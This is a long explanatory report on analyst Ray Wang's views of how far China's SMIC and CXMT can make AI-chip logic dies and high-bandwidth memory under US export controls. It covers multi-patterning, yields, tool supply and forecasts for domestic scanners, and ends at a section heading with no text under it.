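# Ray Wang on SMIC, CXMT and the limits of China's domestic chipmaking

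## Who is Ray Wang, and what must China make at home to build an AI chip?

Ray Wang is a semiconductor analyst who follows memory chips and the US-China technology rivalry. Since late 2024 he has been assessing how far Chinese firms can build AI accelerators without foreign help. These are chip packages built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H20 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. The two most important Chinese manufacturers here are SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, which makes processors, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, which is trying to master the special memory that sits beside them. Wang has published much more about CXMT than about SMIC, which he mentions mainly as a warning of the trouble CXMT may run into. Most of the detailed evidence on SMIC therefore comes from other people.

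### Wang's career and methods

Wang worked on semiconductors and supply chains in South Korea and Taiwan before taking a master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown University. In Washington he held posts at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group and at think tanks including the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment. He also advised technology firms and investors as an independent analyst. Futurum Group (2025), a market research company, gave this background when it appointed him research director for semiconductors in June 2025. His articles on its site run to November 2025. By February 2026 he was writing memory reports for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the chip industry. His first report there that year was Patel, Wang and Xie's *Memory Mania* (2026).

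Reporters also quote another Ray Wang on technology companies, R "Ray" Wang, the founder of Constellation Research. Readers need the speaker's employer to tell which man a press quotation comes from. For example, Ray Wang told CNBC in July 2026 that CXMT was years behind South Korea's SK Hynix in memory for AI, and Webull's account of the remark identifies him as a SemiAnalysis analyst.

Wang wrote his two main early pieces, *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024) and *Mapping China's HBM Advances* (April 2025), alone for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The second relied on what he calls supply-chain checks, meaning information from companies further down the production line, in this case firms that package and test chips. Wang used these checks to calculate in early March 2025 that Nvidia was on pace to ship roughly 1.4 million H20s that year. He told readers that his mid-January check had instead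 pointed to a significant decline in orders. Such checks reveal changes long before official figures do, but they can be out of date within weeks.

By June 2026 Wang had firmer material, because CXMT had applied to list its shares in Shanghai and its prospectus disclosed revenue, margins and product mix. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) combines these filings with SemiAnalysis's Memory Model, a forecast of factory capacity, output and prices that the firm maintains for its clients. The filings limit what the forecast can assume. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, so Wang and colleagues could not assign much of that year's capacity to AI memory. Other numbers are still guesses. Wang and colleagues "suspect" that too few of CXMT's chips work because the company's margins were thin in 2024 and 2025, but low prices could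 also explain those margins. Six people signed the report, so its estimates are not Wang's alone, while he wrote the two ChinaTalk articles by himself. Others wrote what SemiAnalysis published before he joined.

Wang wrote in April 2025 that public data are scarce and Chinese chipmakers' progress is often opaque. Korean memory analysts told him privately that they had the same problem. He also acknowledged that his analysis left out two steps in making AI memory, drilling vertical connections and bonding stacked chips, because they probably posed fewer difficulties for Chinese firms. Fourteen months later, however, Wang and colleagues called stacking the major obstacle to CXMT's AI memory, although they still considered the packaging work that CXMT shares with outside partners relatively manageable.

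### From wafer to package

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. A die is a piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer, and a logic die does the arithmetic. Huawei designed the chip, but a teardown found logic dies from TSMC of Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Epoch AI, a research group that published a study of Huawei's output in 2026. To make such a chip entirely at home, China would need domestic suppliers of the dies and the memory, and a domestic firm able to join them.

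SMIC supplies the logic dies. To make one, engineers coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material beneath, deposit new material and repeat the process for each layer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. SMIC instead uses multi-patterning, which prints one fine layer through several DUV exposures or process steps because a single exposure cannot resolve it. It still depends on foreign DUV machines to do this. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machines were perfectly capable of 7nm-class logic and that some SMIC sites could still receive them.

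"7nm-class" refers to a node, or generation of manufacturing process. The label describes how densely the process packs transistors, and no part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres. A denser node lets a designer fit more arithmetic units in the same area, though the benefit depends on the dies working.

The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get bigger. If defects land at random on a wafer with an average density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is roughly e^(−DA). Suppose there are 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure, not SMIC's). A die of 665 square millimetres, about the size of those in the 910C, would then have a 26% chance of having no defects, and a die of 400 square millimetres would have a 45% chance. Epoch AI thinks this is likely why Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres in its next chip,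 the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC. In December 2024, Wang wrote that SMIC was already struggling to make logic chips below 7nm at commercially viable yields.

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. DRAM nodes have names such as 1y, 1z, 1-alpha and 1-beta, from older to newer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, usually eight or twelve ("8-high" and "12-high"), on top of a base die that routes signals in and out. Its advantage is a very wide connection to the processor. One stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, connects through more than a thousand wires, as Patel, Xie and Bennett explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025).

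CXMT makes the DRAM wafers, and works with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics on the later steps. Huawei has been building a second route, with XMC of Wuhan making HBM wafers and a firm called SJSemi packaging them. A factory that already makes ordinary DRAM needs extra equipment to turn its wafers into HBM:

- Etching machines cut narrow holes through the silicon, and deposition and plating tools fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals up the stack.
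- Grinders thin the wafer from behind until the vias show, and further tools add tiny metal bumps to both faces.
- Bonding machines place one die on another, with an error of a few micrometres at most.

The vias take up room. According to Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of ordinary DDR4 memory at its 1z node but only 0.16 in its HBM3, so a wafer used for HBM yields far fewer bits even without defects. Each bond can also fail. A simplified model in the same report estimates the share of working stacks by raising the success rate of one bond to the power of the number of bonds. If each bond has a 99% chance of success, 92% of stacks with eight bonds work, as do 89% of those with twelve (the report prints 87%). Real stacks do worse, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

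CXMT depends on foreign lithography, as SMIC does, because DRAM also needs DUV scanners. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading tools for the vias from Japanese suppliers. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, judged that the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura already sell etchers good enough for the job, though he warned that the advertised specifications may overstate their performance. Bonding machines come mostly from Hanmi of South Korea. Patel and colleagues described Hanmi's tools for HBM3 as restricted, but Zakaria wrote a few months later that no export control covered bonding equipment for HBM. Both accounts consider access to bonders unlikely to be what stops CXMT. Patel and colleagues think older machines running more slowly would do, at little extra cost.

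The last stage is packaging, which places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board cannot hold so many connections so close together. TSMC's version of this technique, CoWoS, accounted for about 90% of the world's annual capacity when Wang wrote about it in December 2024, and he thought TSMC was unlikely to offer it to leading Chinese AI firms. The Chinese packagers JCET and Tongfu had a "CoWoS-like" technique, but Wang could not tell how well they would join a Chinese processor to Chinese HBM. A bad package can waste good dies and good memory together. Packaging also uses some of the same kinds of etching and lithography tools as the earlier stages, so Wang thought a restriction aimed at any one of the three stages was likely to hamper the others.

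### The American controls

Wang attributed most of China's lag in HBM and packaging as of 2024 to underinvestment rather than export controls. There was little demand for HBM until the AI boom, and even Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019, so it is not surprising that CXMT skipped the product. Export controls have more effect on whether China can now catch up.

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the rule. It targeted Chinese factories making logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing of its repeating lines) of 18 nanometres or less. Americans also needed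 a licence to support production at such factories. The department extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in October 2023.

HBM itself stayed on sale until the end of 2024. On 2 December of that year the department announced controls on HBM, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of firms to which exports need a licence. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), states that the HBM controls cover some memory made abroad, so they can bind Samsung and SK Hynix. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. The package thus restricted China's ability both to buy HBM and to make it. CXMT was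 a conspicuous omission from the 140 names, and it was still not on the Entity List when Patel and colleagues complained in September 2025.

### Why reasoning models need so much memory

According to Wang, HBM made up about half the cost of Nvidia's H100, and the logic die and advanced packaging together made up 40%. He argues that HBM is important because of how language models run.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor reads the model's weights from HBM, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so if a model's weights fill 60 gigabytes, one pass over them takes a fiftieth of a second. A single conversation therefore cannot exceed 50 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Many users can share each pass over the weights,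 but each user has a separate cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. In Futurum Group's *Advanced Packaging and HBM Capacity Remain Key Bottleneck for Global Compute* (2025), Wang gives this growing cache as a reason why memory constrains inference, the running of a trained model. Reasoning models make the problem worse because they generate long intermediate text before they answer.

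Wang's example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit within the American rules for China. The H100 has about 6.7 times as much computing performance, but the H20 has more memory capacity and bandwidth. Wang reported that Chinese demand for the H20 surged in early 2025, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and others released reasoning models, and he argued that its memory made it preferable to the H100 for inference.

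The mechanism is sound, but a model must process the user's prompt before it starts to write, and that stage depends more on computing power, where the H100 is far ahead. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because Chinese firms could not legally buy an H100 instead. Wang noted that buyers may also have been stocking up before a ban, and that they liked Nvidia's software and its reliability in large clusters.

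The ban came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips).

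## How far can SMIC and Chinese toolmakers get without EUV?

Wang's main statement about SMIC comes from an April 2025 passage about CXMT. He wrote that CXMT, without EUV machines, could face the same trouble as SMIC, which had struggled in recent years to improve its yield and die size and to produce at scale. He gave no figures, and his December 2024 remark about SMIC's yields below 7nm is just as brief. The South China Morning Post tagged five stories with his name between July 2025 and January 2026, but none has a headline about SMIC or chipmaking tools. Testing his claim requires other people's numbers, including a SemiAnalysis forecast of SMIC's capacity made before he joined the firm.

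### Printing fine lines with DUV light

The finest repeating pattern a scanner can print in one exposure has a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 2k₁λ/NA. In this formula, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV scanners, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between lens and wafer to reach an NA of 1.35. Their limit with 193-nanometre light is about 71 nanometres, though in practice factories stay closer to 80. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, has a limit of about 20 nanometres.

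SMIC's newest process, N+3, has lines less than half as far apart as a single DUV exposure allows. SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut open a chip made with it, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, at a pitch of about 32 nanometres. They infer that SMIC used self-aligned quadruple patterning, which doubles the number of lines twice:

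1. A DUV scanner prints temporary bars at a pitch of 128 nanometres.
2. A deposition tool coats the bars with a thin film, over their tops and down their sides.
3. An etching tool clears the film from the flat surfaces, and another step removes the bars. The film on the sides stays behind as two thin walls for each bar, at a pitch of 64 nanometres.
4. Engineers repeat the coating and etching with the walls in place of the bars, which brings the pitch down to 32.
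5. Further exposures cut away the stretches of line that the circuit does not need, and an etching tool transfers the rest into the silicon.

The chip's lowest layer of wires, at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, appears to need the same treatment. The two layers above it, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only one doubling. STEEL Team and colleagues also examined a MediaTek chip that TSMC made on its comparable N6 process, and found no layer of wires that needed more than one doubling.

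The extra steps take up machine time and require more masks, the plates that hold the patterns. They also introduce errors. The thickness of the film sets the width of the final lines, and in the Kirin 9030 the lowest wires alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nanometres. The cutting exposures have to land within a few nanometres of lines made in earlier steps. Any step can also drop a particle on the wafer or break a line. In the yield formula e^(−DA), the defect density D adds up the defects from every step, so more steps lower the yield.

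At the invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre used earlier, 26% of the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimetre AI dies would have no defects, compared with 76% of Kirin 9030 phone chips, which cover about 140 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the AI dies or 450 of the phone chips, so it would give about 21 good AI dies or 340 good phone chips. If extra patterning steps doubled the defect density, the AI die's yield would fall to 7% and the phone chip's to 57%. Real accelerators can do better than this, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

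### What N+3 achieved

SMIC has done well on density without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that its N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. N+3's lowest wires are also closer together than those in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which are 36 nanometres apart. STEEL Team and colleagues warn against reading much into the Intel comparison, because it covers a single layer and Intel's process is well ahead overall.

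N+3 is SMIC's third 7nm-class generation, after N+1 and N+2, the process Huawei used when it returned to Chinese-made phone chips in 2023. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights also measured the Kirin 9030, and its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* puts the process well short of commercial 5nm nodes, though some observers had guessed that the chip was 5nm. SMIC has improved a great deal but still trails TSMC, which began 7nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2nm.

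The lag also appears in power consumption. A low-power core in Apple's current phone chip does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's core designs account for part of that gap, and its chips are made on much newer TSMC nodes, so the comparison exaggerates SMIC's own shortfall.

SMIC could increase transistor density further with DUV. STEEL Team and colleagues describe a hypothetical N+4 with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5. SMIC would have to shrink the layout's basic building blocks from 228 to 198 nanometres in height and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. The team considers each change plausible by itself but expects the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. An N+5 might reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring to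 the back of the wafer, but it would cost much more than rivals pay for similar density.

Huawei has a different plan for the years after that, called LogicFolding. It would split a block of logic across two or more dies and bond them face to face, which shortens the wires between them. Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, but that figure counts the transistors in every layer of the stack and the area of only one. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that, by the same method, AMD's MI450X accelerator already has a theoretical density of 460 million in 2026.

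The lack of EUV has not yet stopped SMIC from making denser chips, but it has made each gain in density more expensive, largely by lowering yields.

### Yield and capacity

SMIC does not publish yields for Huawei's accelerators, and the available estimates are second-hand. The Korean outlet ChosunBiz put the yield of the Ascend 910B at around 20% after more than half a year of mass production and reported frequent equipment failures, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024). A press article reposted in an online forum, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 30% for SMIC's AI chips at the end of 2025. There is no yield figure for N+3, but Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by the website 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" from printing such tightly spaced wires with DUV.

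SemiAnalysis has called SMIC's yields both good and poor, and die size can explain the difference. An early SemiAnalysis article said SMIC had good yield on the Kirin 9000S, an N+2 phone chip. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes poor, and blamed immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. If 20% to 30% of the Ascend's 665-square-millimetre dies work, the yield formula implies between 0.18 and 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 71% to 78% of chips the size of the Kirin 9030 would work, which is a decent result for a phone chip.

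This also supports Wang's grouping of yield with die size, because a less dense process needs a bigger die for the same circuit. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes a workaround of making smaller dies and joining them with advanced packaging. Huawei's move to smaller dies in the Ascend 950 fits that approach.

Wang's third complaint, about scale, has less support. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called these figures conservative. If they are right, SMIC is expanding quickly without EUV. But they wrote that only a fairly small share of that capacity went to Ascend dies, because phone processors made better business sense at such yields. Huawei could manage with that share for a while because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies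 from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026.

Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, it halved its forecast of Chinese revenue from AI chips because of SMIC's yields, and it expects SMIC to process at most 18,000 AI-chip wafers a month by 2027. This is consistent with the 80,000 figure, which also includes phone chips and everything else at 7nm and below. At 21 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier illustration, 18,000 wafers a month would still yield about 4.5 million dies a year, enough for more than 2 million 910Cs if Huawei could get enough memory for them.

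Evidence from 2026 suggests that customers want more chips than SMIC can make. Liang and Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 chipmakers were competing for its limited 7nm-class capacity in July. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and that the company raised its prices. That percentage covers the whole company, including its many older production lines, so it is weak evidence of how heavily the advanced lines were used.

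Other factories may relieve the pressure. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, and STEEL Team and colleagues write that the government told it to. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali aims to process several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in AllMind's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030*. Huawei is also building its own factories, but all of these factories will need the same scarce machines.

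### The machines Wang worried about

Wang said more about CXMT's tools than about SMIC's. In April 2025, he thought CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to sustain its DRAM and HBM production through 2026 or 2027. He also reported that American toolmakers had told their maintenance staff at CXMT to leave, which was already affecting its development work. He saw a way for CXMT to make one or two more DRAM generations with DUV, but he expected the most advanced memory to eventually require EUV.

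Stockpiled scanners and etchers keep working for many years if maintained, so Wang's date makes most sense as the point when CXMT would have no spare machines for new lines and would run short of parts. The date also assumes that deliveries stop, but some continue. Patel and colleagues explained how Chinese firms keep buying. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to pass similar ones, which can take six months or never happen. In the meantime, Chinese factories place rush orders for years' worth of tools. Other machines can arrive through third countries, because Japan and the Netherlands have no matching controls on re-exports.

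Chinese toolmakers are also replacing some of the foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that their share of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, passing the government's 30% target for 2025. The share exceeded 40% in etching and deposition and reached 25% in metrology, the measurement of patterns on the wafer. Naura became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025 sales, and AMEC's revenue grew by more than 30% that year. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm closely tied to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2025. Wang said at the time that SiCarrier and lithography got much of the media's attention while China's progress in memory went unreported.

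These strengths matter for SMIC because multi-patterning shifts work from the scanner to deposition and etching tools, where Chinese suppliers have advanced most. But purchase shares are a poor guide to independence, because they combine simple tools for old processes with difficult ones for new processes, and because a production line can't run if it lacks even one essential machine. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC joined a co-founder of SMIC in calling the domestic tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

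Lithography is the weakest area for Chinese toolmakers. They supplied 18% of the equipment in 2025, mostly for packaging and older chips. SMEE, the state's traditional champion, has a scanner for 90nm chips. It announced a 28nm immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has put it to use.

### Homemade scanners

In July 2026 a state-backed Shanghai company began making immersion DUV machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary whose scanner SMIC had been testing since 2025. The planned output is small for "mass production". Tom's Hardware reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs around 130 immersion systems in a typical year. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due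 to receive the first machines for trials. Many key parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back output.

The machine reportedly prints 28nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multi-patterning. Whether it can do so economically depends on its speed and its overlay (how precisely it aligns one exposure with the last), and the company has disclosed neither. ASML's best immersion machine keeps overlay to 2.5 nanometres. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a simpler scanner with an overlay specification of 15 nanometres. An error that large would misplace a cut by almost half the distance between the lowest wires in N+3.

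A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Air and ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors. ASML's machines make the light by firing lasers at droplets of tin. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers are working on the programme. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, although Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

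The power of the EUV light source largely determines how many wafers a scanner can expose in an hour. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, and a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source and claimed that 90% of its content was Chinese. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) put it three to five years from mass production. The light source is also only one part of a scanner. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star (*China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume production within ten years.

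### When might they be ready?

The most explicit public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It defines success as large-scale commercial production on domestic machines, so a working prototype does not count. It uses ASML's history in two ways. One method takes a start date for China's efforts and adds the time the global industry took to go from its first efforts to commercial production. The other matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and adds the time that ASML and its customers needed from there.

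| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for 7nm chips | Industry history | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 |
| DUV machines for 7nm chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 |
| EUV machines for 5nm chips | Industry history | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| EUV machines for 5nm chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

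Low and colleagues therefore suggest the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting points for forecasters to adjust. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, can hire ASML's former engineers and take its machines apart, and has state funding. AI could also speed up the research, though Low and colleagues are very uncertain by how much. But China lacks suppliers as experienced as Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to risk wafers on inferior domestic scanners.

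The forecast predates the news about Aishengna by a month, but the news hardly changes it. ASML's NXT:1950i came out in 2009. From then, ASML took six years to ship a scanner capable of 7nm, and TSMC took nine to start 7nm production. If the new machine is equivalent to the NXT:1950i, the same intervals counted from 2026 give 2032 to 2035. SMIC's knowledge of how to make 7nm-class chips on DUV machines is a better reason than the news to expect an earlier date. TSMC had to develop its process while ASML was developing the scanner, so a Chinese toolmaker can skip some of the time they needed. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines, as well as EUV machines that were not yet commercial.

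Even on Patel's timetable, Chinese scanners will not be plentiful until several years after the date Wang gave for the end of CXMT's stockpile. Until then SMIC and CXMT depend on the ASML machines they already own and on those that the Dutch government still lets them import. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and YMTC, and would stop anyone from servicing the ones they already have. The bill was still pending in early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) discussed it. Chinese factories have been preparing for such a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. A ban on servicing would probably hurt sooner than a ban on sales, because a scanner that drifts out of alignment spoils multi-patterned layers first.

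## How many years behind is CXMT in high-bandwidth memory?

Wang put the gap at six to eight years in December 2024, about four in April 2025 and roughly four again in July 2026. The estimate fell between the first two dates because Wang changed what he was comparing, not because CXMT gained several years on its rivals in four months.

### How Wang counts the years

The December 2024 figure comes from when each company began mass-producing HBM2. Samsung started in 2016 and SK Hynix in 2018. CXMT started in the second half of 2024, according to press reports, which puts it eight years behind Samsung and six behind SK Hynix. Wang also used this range to forecast that CXMT could match HBM3E, the best HBM then on sale, in roughly six to eight years, or between 2030 and 2032. He thought export controls on tools might delay it further.

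In April 2025, Wang used the same subtraction to estimate CXMT's lag in two generations that it had not yet made. CXMT was reportedly developing HBM3 for mass production in 2026, and Hyundai Motor Securities, a brokerage in Seoul, reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3E in 2027. Wang put the HBM3 lag at four years. He did not give the leaders' starting date, but a four-year lag implies 2022, when SK Hynix began.

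| Generation | Leaders' start | CXMT's start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 (Samsung), 2018 (SK Hynix) | 2024 | 8 or 6 years |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 2026 (expected) | 4 years |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 2027 (planned) | 3 years |

The HBM2 gap was so wide partly because CXMT was founded only in 2016, the year Samsung started making HBM2. CXMT then saved time by skipping HBM2E. Wang says the likely reason is that most Chinese accelerators already had HBM2E, so little demand would remain by the time CXMT had its own version. A shrinking gap was therefore plausible, but the lower figures depended on CXMT meeting its targets, while the HBM2 figure described something that had already happened.

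The July 2026 figure comes from an interview with CNBC. Webull's *Forget Micron And SanDisk* (2026), a reprint of a story by the financial news site Benzinga, quotes Wang as saying, "On HBM, they are roughly four years behind." He does not specify a generation of HBM in the quotation, but a four-year gap fits HBM3, which SK Hynix began mass-producing in mid-2022 and CXMT was still struggling to make in mid-2026.

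Start dates are a crude measure, because a company can start mass production with very little output and poor yields. CXMT's HBM2, for example, supposedly entered mass production in 2024, yet CXMT still earned almost all its revenue from ordinary memory in 2025. Quality also varies within a generation. Wang pointed out that Samsung had struggled for two years to qualify its HBM3E with Nvidia, even though it was nominally level with SK Hynix. We also can't infer from a four-year gap in HBM3 when CXMT will make HBM4, which SK Hynix was preparing to launch when Wang wrote in April 2025.

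### The case for HBM3 and HBM3E without EUV

Wang was optimistic in 2025 because CXMT could already make ordinary DRAM at the 1y and 1z nodes, which are also used for HBM3 dies.

CXMT had got there quickly by starting from another company's technology. Wang and colleagues trace its first process to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents and hired one of its senior engineers, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who knew which design choices would work in a factory as well as in a laboratory. It also recruited heavily from South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Wang and colleagues think the people CXMT hired now matter more to its progress than the ageing patents.

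TechInsights measured a DDR5 memory chip made with G4, CXMT's fourth process generation, and found a feature size of 16.0 nanometres, according to the industry website SemiWiki. The 1z nodes of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron range from 15.8 to 16.2 nanometres. Those companies began mass-producing comparable chips in 2021, which put CXMT about three years behind in ordinary DRAM. Wang added that CXMT's die was larger than its rivals' and that nobody had verified its yield.

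HBM3E needs the next nodes, 1-alpha or 1-beta. Most memory makers adopted EUV around these nodes, but Micron introduced its 1-alpha DRAM in 2021 without it. Wang took this as evidence that CXMT could do the same. He still thought it was too early to predict when CXMT would launch HBM3E, and he considered a launch by 2026 unlikely.

Even so, he expected CXMT to need EUV eventually, as every other memory maker had. Existing controls would also make it harder for CXMT to expand production, even of memory it knew how to make. In December 2024 he had argued that the three leaders would earn far more from HBM than CXMT could, and would have more to reinvest in the next generation, because Chinese accelerators accounted for about 1% of the world's HBM consumption that year. In April 2025 he left open whether CXMT could keep up with each new generation.

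Money is less of a problem for CXMT now, because a shortage of ordinary DRAM raised its operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. But in the prospectus for its share listing, CXMT allocated RMB 29.5 billion (about $4.1 billion) to DRAM production lines and research without mentioning HBM.

### Where the equipment runs out

In a more sceptical ChinaTalk article from late 2025, Zakaria asked which generation of HBM CXMT could reach with the equipment available to it. He expected the company to start having trouble at HBM4 and serious trouble at HBM4E.

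One difficulty is making the DRAM. Each memory cell needs two contacts, one leading to the wire that reads the cell and the other to the capacitor, and both must reach the cell's transistor without touching the buried wire that switches it on. The room for error shrinks with every node. Micron used DUV with quadruple patterning through 1-beta, then used EUV for a single layer at the next node, 1-gamma. Zakaria concluded that CXMT could also reach 1-beta but would probably stall at 1-gamma, which would make HBM4E difficult to produce.

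He wrote that without EUV such nodes would be impossible or have terrible yields. But he cites estimates that EUV improves yield by only 3–5% at advanced nodes and removes 20–30% of the process steps. If those estimates are right, 1-gamma without EUV would probably be expensive rather than impossible, especially since Micron needed EUV for only one layer.

The other reason is the base die at the bottom of the stack. Memory makers used to build it with a DRAM process, but HBM4 needs so much bandwidth that SK Hynix and Samsung switched to logic processes. Their HBM4 sends more than 10 gigabits a second through each pin. Micron kept a DRAM base die and reached about 9. The industry standard requires at least 8. Zakaria estimates that CXMT would lose about 10% of its bandwidth if it copied Micron. CXMT could instead use a cheaper 12nm logic die, though the best products use 5nm or below. SMIC's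 7nm-class processes fall between the two, but makers of AI processors are already competing for that capacity.

Zakaria was much less worried about the other equipment. DRAM makers etch very deep, narrow holes for the capacitors, and he thought Chinese etching tools were close to good enough for this. CXMT was also having trouble with high-k metal gates, a combination of materials that reduces leakage in the transistors around the memory array. He attributed the trouble to inexperience with the process, since China could make most of the necessary tools.

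Like Wang, he expected CXMT to make HBM3 in 2026, although he thought yields would take time to improve. His scepticism therefore applied mainly to the years after HBM3.

### HBM3 arrives late, if at all

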